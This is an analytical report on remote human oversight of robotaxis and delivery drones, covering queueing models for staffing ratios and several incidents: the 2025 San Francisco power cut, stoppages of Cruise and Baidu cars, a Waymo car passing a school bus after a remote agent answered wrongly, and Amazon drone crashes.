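The ratio is 1:20 in every row, and the operators are equally busy. The lone operator is free for 24 minutes of each hour, but a car that requests help while the operator is handling another car still has to wait. When ten operators share the work, one is usually free. Two companies could therefore both accurately report 1:20 even if one company's cars waited about 60 times as long as the other's.

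The formula overstates the wait for a very small fleet because it uses a constant request rate, however many cars are waiting. A waiting car can't send a second request, so in a fleet of 20 the rate falls noticeably as the queue grows. With this correction, the lone operator's cars wait about 50 seconds on average. The correction makes little difference for 200 cars.

Pooling operators, as Waymo does, therefore improves service as well as saving money. A small company can make up for its size by assigning fewer cars to each operator. Adding a second operator for the same 20 cars, a ratio of 1:10, would cut the average wait to about four seconds.

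### When the requests have one cause

A power cut or a storm can make many cars request help for the same reason, so their requests are no longer independent. Suppose 100 of the 200 cars send a request at the same moment and all ten operators are free. The first ten cars get help immediately and the next ten wait 45 seconds. The last ten wait for nine rounds of 45-second sessions, which take nearly seven minutes. The average wait is almost three and a half minutes. The other 100 cars keep sending their usual requests, so the queue takes nearly ten minutes to clear.

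A larger pool doesn't help if the surge grows with the fleet. If 1,000 of 2,000 cars request help at once and 100 operators are free, the last cars still wait 405 seconds. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) works out how to staff a remote centre when requests arrive in large batches. These batches come mainly from a proposed system in which a car approaching an uncertain situation simulates many possible futures and sends them to different people for advice. The paper bases staffing on the probability that demand exceeds what the staff can handle. This works better for surges than staffing for average demand, but it requires an estimate of how large the batches will be.

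Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every car were automated and needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. In his extreme example, the authorities lock down Boston, where about 147,000 cars are on the road at any moment, and all of those cars need a remote driver at once. The whole country's operators could not cope, even if every one of them came to work.

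Some surges last for hours. In the next table, there are still ten operators, 200 cars and 45-second sessions, but each car drives for less time between requests.

| Driving time between requests | Cars waiting at any moment | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | Fewer than 1 | 1 second |
| 12 minutes | 28 | About 2 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 82 | About 6 minutes |

Doubling the rate of requests makes the average wait more than 100 times as long, because the operators are then always busy. The queue stops growing only because the cars waiting in it send no new requests.

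### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

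Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that its cars don't usually wait for an agent's answer, but that they do for these checks. A shortage of agents could therefore hold cars at junctions even when the cars are working as designed.

Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. The cars met more of them as evening came, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars' requests for help increasingly overloaded the remote agents. Requests rose far above the usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

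829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", but that figure matches the number of stops, not cars.

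Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 30-second check, 70 agents, the number Waymo had on duty the following February, could have handled them all in 50 minutes. Agents would also have been helping cars in other cities, and Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received. Still, the day's total seems manageable. The problem was more likely that too many requests came within an hour or so, or that each crossing took more than 30 seconds of agents' time.

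The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first to clear a jam. A queue that treats every request as independent could assign the next available agent a car that can't move because another Waymo is in front of it.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many others because its staff were busy with the emergency.

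An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a stopped Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called the company about the car at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would come. Another Waymo fully blocked a street near a fire. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The surge in requests did not cause all of the trouble. Firefighters had to move a Waymo at the burning substation soon after 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the agents fell behind. Most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

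Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's figures mostly support him. The company had designed a check that kept cars waiting for a person, but did not have enough people available when cars across a large part of the city needed the check at once. The distinction is not sharp, though, because better software could have made most of the checks unnecessary.

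At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the agents' location had not affected the outcome, which is plausible given that cars waited for minutes. They did not say how many staff the company had added to handle surges and, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Supervisor Myrna Melgar called Waymo's support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster, which fairly describes a ratio based on average demand.

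### When the connection or the software fails

More operators can shorten the queue for help only if they can connect to the cars. On 28 June 2022, 13 Cruise cars stopped on Gough Street, a main road in San Francisco, and blocked several lanes. City and County of San Francisco (2023) reports that workers took hours to remove them by hand. Cruise blamed a lost connection between the cars and their remote advisers. Even with one adviser for each car, all 13 would have been cut off.

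On 11 August 2023, ten more Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise first blamed limited bandwidth caused by a music festival more than four miles away. Five days later, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), it said instead that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, that others had queued behind it, and that the jam had taken about 15 minutes to clear. Cruise still said that slow connections had kept its advisers from quickly guiding several cars. The city doubted that one pedestrian could explain stopped cars on more than one street.

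A festival crowd can block robotaxis and overload the mobile networks at the same time, so a car may lose its connection just when it needs help. Cruise told regulators that its planned Origin vehicle would carry SIM cards from three mobile networks and could keep driving for a time without a connection, unless it needed a remote adviser.

Slow connections can also overload operators who would otherwise keep up. In the example with ten operators and 200 cars, suppose lag stretches each session from 45 to 90 seconds. All ten operators would always be busy, and about 28 cars would be waiting for help, each for more than four minutes on average. This would happen even though the company still had one operator for every 20 cars and received no more requests than usual.

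The largest stoppage came in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, and officials and Apollo Go staff went out to respond, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

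The police said only that the cause was a "system failure". Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car cited a "network issue" after about 30 minutes. It also quotes a professor who suspected a breakdown in communication. If the professor is right, China's guideline of one operator for every three robotaxis would have meant 33 operators on duty, none of them able to move any of the 100 cars.

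More staff might still have helped the passengers. A passenger named Lu was stuck in the middle of the Third Ring Road while trucks sped past on both sides. His video, described in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, shows the car's system repeatedly disconnecting his calls for help. Enough staff on a telephone line that didn't depend on the car's connection could have advised him and sent someone to him.

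| Event | Cars | Likely cause | Could more remote operators have freed the cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, June 2022 | 13 Cruise | Lost connection | No |
| San Francisco, August 2023 | 10 Cruise | Disputed; a pedestrian and slow connections | Only a little |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | 829 Waymo in the area | Too many requests at once | Many of them |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | At least 100 Baidu | "System failure", perhaps in communications | Probably not |

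Stoppages like these rarely lead directly to crashes. NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, found no crash or injury from the Cruise stoppages it reviewed and concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops (*PE22014 Close Resume*, 2024). But crash statistics don't include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

### Reserve staff and software that asks less

A company can prepare for surges by keeping more operators on duty than it normally needs. In the example with 200 cars, 50 operators would reach the last of 100 simultaneous requests after 45 seconds, but the ratio would be 1:4. At $30 an hour, the 40 extra operators would cost about $10.5 million a year, or more than $52,000 per car. Calling in staff from home or from other duties costs much less, but they need time to arrive and log in. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service less than an hour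 after requests rose sharply.

A reserve guarantees free operators up to a stated number, but a ratio doesn't, because an average of four of the same ten operators are free when each car needs help 3% of the time and none are when it needs help 5% of the time. A company that pools its operators across many cities also has a reserve of sorts, since they can switch from quiet cities to the one in trouble, unless a software fault affects every city at once.

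Waymo has instead focused on reducing requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more information and makes them less likely to request help at dark traffic signals. This costs much less than a reserve and helps more as the fleet grows. If simultaneous requests fell from 100 to 20, the same ten operators would get to the last one in 45 seconds instead of nearly seven minutes.

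Reducing requests guarantees a shorter queue only for problems the engineers foresaw. A system for blackouts won't help much with a flood or a damaged bridge. Reducing requests also removes a check that Waymo once considered worth having. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars handle dark signals well, but Waymo hasn't published how many involved an agent, so the crossings don't show how well the cars do alone.

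### Taking cars off the road

In theory, withdrawing cars shortens waits quickly. In the long surge, with each car driving only eight minutes between requests, removing 100 of the 200 cars would cut the average wait from about six minutes to less than 20 seconds. Zoox already plans to reduce the number of cars available when its remote staff are too busy, and a company can send one instruction to park to its whole fleet without waiting for an agent to handle each car.

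This was hard during the power cut, because a car returning to a depot may have to cross more dark junctions and send more requests. Waymo had started calling cars back at about 3 pm because its own facilities had also lost power. It later told cars to pull over and park, then returned them in waves. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says he called the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road immediately, and that Waymo complied.

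An automatic trigger could get cars withdrawn sooner than a mayor could. Waymo now has internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that its staff can respond faster. A rule requiring a company to withdraw cars whenever the average wait passed a set limit would guarantee that the fleet shrank to fit the available staff. If the connection failed, the instruction would not reach the cars, so they would also need a program for parking on their own.

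China responded more broadly to the Wuhan stoppage, suspending new robotaxi licences and stopping companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). A cap on fleet size restricts companies that have had no failures, but it also limits how many cars one failure can leave in the road. An operator ratio doesn't limit that number, because a company can meet any ratio with a fleet of 10,000 cars that all depend on the same server.

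### What a response-time standard has to specify

A response-time standard limits how long someone may wait for an answer and lets the company choose whether to meet that limit with more staff, better software or fewer cars. California sets a 30-second limit for answering emergency officials' calls. During the power cut, the dispatchers called Waymo 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold.

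The company need not have many people to meet the limit for those calls. If each call took five minutes and the calls came at random over the five hours, three people with no other duties could have answered about 98% of them immediately. In practice the company would need more than three, because police and firefighters on the street also call and emergencies bunch the calls together. But a dedicated emergency line costs little compared with employing enough agents for every car, and a company can meet a ratio of agents to cars without having such a line.

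A standard for answering the cars' own requests would need a set measurement period. Suppose a company had to answer 98% of requests within 30 seconds, measured over a month. In the example with ten operators and 200 cars, the fleet makes about 345,000 requests a month, so nearly 7,000 could be answered late. The company could have 100 cars stop at once every day and still comply. If the standard applied to each hour separately, the company would fail it on the first day.

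A quick answer also doesn't guarantee that the car moves. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, and firefighters then have to do it themselves. A limit on how long it takes to clear the street would cover field crews and tow trucks as well as agents. It would be harder to meet in a disaster, when those crews have to get through the same traffic.

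Regulators could also test a company before the next emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and exercises with city agencies to test those plans. In such an exercise, a company could send its agents 800 simulated requests without warning on an ordinary evening, and the city could measure how long they take to respond.

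## When the operator gives a wrong answer or notices too late

A remote agent can answer within seconds and still be wrong, and a drone pilot with few aircraft to watch can still miss an obstacle. An operator-to-machine ratio measures how many people are on duty, not how good or timely their judgment is. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, then illegally drove past it after a remote agent answered a question incorrectly.

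### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

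The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past in the lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody crashed.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the Waymo did no worse than the drivers around it, and at first it did better. Education Week (2026) also reports that some security videos show human drivers passing buses alongside automated vehicles. But the Waymo had stopped, as the law required, and stayed there until a person gave it a wrong answer. Without an answer, it might have waited for the bus to leave, or its software might have resolved the question, correctly or incorrectly.

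Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests Waymo was short of staff. An agent was free and replied while the bus was still stopped. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture, but both problems are less likely for an agent in Michigan than for one in the Philippines. The account doesn't include how long the agent took, how clear the pictures were or how many requests the agent had already handled that morning.

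Waymo had also blamed an incorrect prompt from a remote assistant when one of its cars ran a red light in 2024, according to *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. Koopman told the same publication that all robotaxis will need remote staff for the foreseeable future, so the important question is whether the safety concept behind the arrangement is acceptable. He complained that Waymo makes many claims about rigorous practices but has no ongoing independent oversight.

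### Why software can reject a path but accept a false answer

All seven companies assured Markey in letters that their systems would not follow dangerous advice. Motional writes that its vehicle won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. Zoox writes that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors. If an agent proposes a route through a parked van, the laser sensors detect the van and the software rejects the route. A check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong with driving past the school bus, because the bus stood on the other side of the street and the road ahead was open. The danger was that children might step into the road a moment later.

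Questions about whether a signal is active are different. The software usually sends them because its camera and sensor data are inconclusive, so it has little evidence for overruling the agent. If the software had been confident that the bus's signals were active, it would have had grounds to reject the "No".

A calculation shows how much one answer can change. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 60%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to

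(0.60 × 0.01) ÷ (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

If the software had started at 95%, the probability would still fall to about 16% after the same answer. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an agent's answer, but a system that gives this much weight to its agents' answers will usually follow a wrong answer unless its starting probability for the right one was already close to 100%.

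The engineers also have to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. Waiting for a bus takes a minute or so, while driving past it could kill a child. If the car had to wait until the probability of active signals fell below one in a thousand, a single "No" would not be enough in either example. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the 1.5% to about 0.015% if the two agents' mistakes were unrelated. But if glare hid the red lights in the pictures, both agents would probably make the same mistake.

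Extra staff could improve the answers as well as shorten the wait, for example by giving second opinions. These would add little work if the company reserved them for questions about school buses, red lights and similar situations. A ratio alone wouldn't ensure this, because a company could hire twice as many agents and still let one person answer each question.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which the agent believed, and the software could have compared each answer with what it had detected.

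### What investigators have found since

Waymo's cars had passed school buses the previous autumn for a different reason. Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA that an August 2025 software release changed how its system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

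Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, but the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In the January case, two months after the update, the car stopped and asked a remote agent, but the update couldn't prevent the agent from letting it proceed.

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* of December 2025, NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also requested video of any remote help and an explanation of how Waymo changes the agents' interface. The answers could reveal a confusing screen or a bad instruction, which a count of agents would miss.

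In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street.

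Waymo responded that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so the public can't tell how many later ones began with an agent's wrong answer rather than a software error.

The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo that passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports a further case on 25 March. The board intends to recommend ways to prevent such incidents, but by September 2026 it had not published any recommendations or a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

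### How staffing affects the quality of answers

The number of wrong answers depends on how many requests operators answer and how often they err. In the earlier queueing example, a fleet of 200 cars with ten operators makes about 345,000 requests a month. If operators get one in 10,000 wrong, they give about 35 wrong answers a month. Twenty operators would answer sooner, but they would still give about 35 wrong answers unless the lighter workload made them more careful.

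An agent with a queue of waiting cars may look too briefly at a scene, because companies assess agents on speed. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. The companies' letters don't include error rates at different workloads, which would show how often agents make mistakes by rushing.

Working hours may matter as much as the ratio. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's agents work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies could have a ratio of 1:20, but an agent in the twelfth hour of a night shift is probably more likely to misread a picture than one on a shorter shift.

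The companies also respond to mistakes differently. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification until the agent has retrained. May Mobility recreates the event as a simulation for training, and Aurora looks for the cause of the error and may change its software or procedures. Retraining helps if the agent was careless, but if the camera picture was poor or the question was ambiguous, the next agent may make the same mistake.

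Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Only Motional answered directly, and it said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

### Milliseconds of delay and seconds of thought

The table gives the one-way connection delays, or latency, that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
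|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not listed |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Video reaches a remote driver late, and the driver's commands then reach the car late. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, the car brakes 0.3 seconds later than it would with an equally alert driver on board. At 30 mph, it travels another four metres in that time. The remote driver also has to correct the steering continuously using slightly old pictures. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

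Remote drivers can crash even at low speed. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had submitted four more crash reports to NHTSA, including one classified as a remote operator collision.

When a remote agent gives advice, the time the agent takes to respond matters much more than the connection delay. Suppose an agent takes eight seconds to understand a scene and reply. The exchange takes 8.3 seconds from a US centre and 8.5 seconds from the Philippines. If the scene is unclear and the agent needs 12 seconds, the extra four seconds are 20 times the difference between the two countries. Markey's office is right that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its US delay, but it also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

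Even a correct answer can go out of date in the seconds an agent spends thinking. An agent might look at a school bus before the driver puts out the stop arm, decide that its signals are off, and reply after the arm is out. Waymo's software checks advice against current sensor data, but this protects children near the bus only if the software recognises that the signal has changed. Discarding an answer about a signal if the agent's view was more than a few seconds old would reduce the risk, but agents would have to answer some questions again.

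Remote operators can be most useful when a problem lasts for minutes. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB found that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and that an agent in Michigan contacted 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. By contrast, apparently nobody at Cruise called the emergency services after its crash.

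Sometimes a person at the scene solves the problem instead of the remote agent. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove the car away, Axios reported.

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Both drones fell and a battery fire broke out, but nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes National Transportation Safety Board records, gives a detailed timeline.

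| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 am | The mobile crane arrives |
| About 6:58 am | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
| 7:30–8:00 am | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 am | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49 am | It hits the crane, 1.25 miles away |
| 9:56 am | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58 am | It hits the crane |

Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. Workers raised the crane to about 197 feet at least half an hour after the first scan. The drones' planned route was at about 200 feet, but the crane operator estimated that the drones struck the crane between 150 and 165 feet. The weather was clear, with ten miles of visibility.

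The pilot probably couldn't see the crane. Amazon says nobody monitors a live camera feed from its drones, and a crane doesn't broadcast its position as many aircraft do. If the display showed no crane, giving each pilot one drone instead of ten would not have prevented the first collision.

The second collision is harder to excuse because there were more than seven minutes in which to pause departures. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03, and the second drone took off at 9:56:25, according to its own entry in NTSB Reports (2025). The NTSB's factual reports don't cover what the pilot saw, whether the lost drone triggered an alert, what commands were available or how many drones the pilot was overseeing, so it is unclear whether the pilot missed a warning, received none or had no authority to stop the flight.

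Fewer drones per pilot could have made the second collision more likely. A pilot responsible for both flights might have seen the first drone disappear and held back the second. With a separate pilot for each drone, the second pilot might have had no reason to worry unless someone told them about the first. Cruise's staff had a similar problem when information stayed in one office for hours.

More frequent scans would have addressed the cause directly. With scans five hours apart, a crane that can go up at any time stands unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut that to 30 minutes, but they would need more ground crew, who aren't included in a ratio of pilots to drones.

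AVbrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon's internal review found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and that the company promised new procedures for moving obstacles. That finding depends on a narrow idea of what the technology should do. The drones may have worked as Amazon intended, but a system that sends a second drone along a route where the first just disappeared lacks a useful safeguard.

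Some drone failures leave a pilot no time to act. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that two MK30 drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. After a software update, their laser sensors registered rain as the ground, and the drones shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up. An object dropped from 200 feet lands in about three and a half seconds, ignoring air resistance. Even a pilot watching only one drone could hardly have diagnosed the fault and restarted the propellers in time.

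Another MK30 crashed in Oregon in February 2025, while Amazon was testing the drone's automatic response to an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff had placed a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone overhead. Such a test can show how the aircraft handles obstacles, but it provides little evidence about how well a pilot can oversee many flights. The NTSB also doesn't investigate every incident. It declined a later case that caused only minor damage, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

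### What crash rates can't show about staffing

Waymo reports a serious-crash rate 90% below that of human drivers. That rate reflects the cars and their remote staff together, so we can't tell from it how much of the reduction comes from the staff, or whether the rate would have been different with 35 or 140 agents instead of 70.

The school bus cases don't affect that rate because nobody crashed, so the agent's wrong answer in Austin counts the same as a correct one. The agent's 911 call in Santa Monica doesn't improve the rate either, because the crash had already happened. Violation counts are a better measure of mistakes like the one in Austin, but they include only the violations someone notices. The Austin bus had cameras that record passing vehicles. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations, which could mean that the cars drove better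 there or that nobody recorded the violations.

Comparing periods with different ratios wouldn't isolate the effect of staffing, because Waymo also changed its software, cities and roads as it grew. Even a controlled trial would take too long if it counted only serious crashes. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash every 10 million miles, and extra staff would prevent a tenth of them. To distinguish that effect from chance, the company would need about 8 billion miles at each staffing level, enough for roughly 800 crashes at the lower one. At the four million miles a week that Waymo drove in February 2026, each half of the trial would last nearly 40 years.

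Wrong answers are easier to study because agents answer so many questions. Waymo already trains agents with recordings of real events. It could insert 10,000 recorded scenes with known answers into quiet shifts and another 10,000 into busy ones. If agents got 100 wrong in the quiet shifts and 150 in the busy ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the company would have evidence that a heavier workload harms judgment. The scenes would have to look like ordinary requests, since agents who recognise a test will probably take more care.
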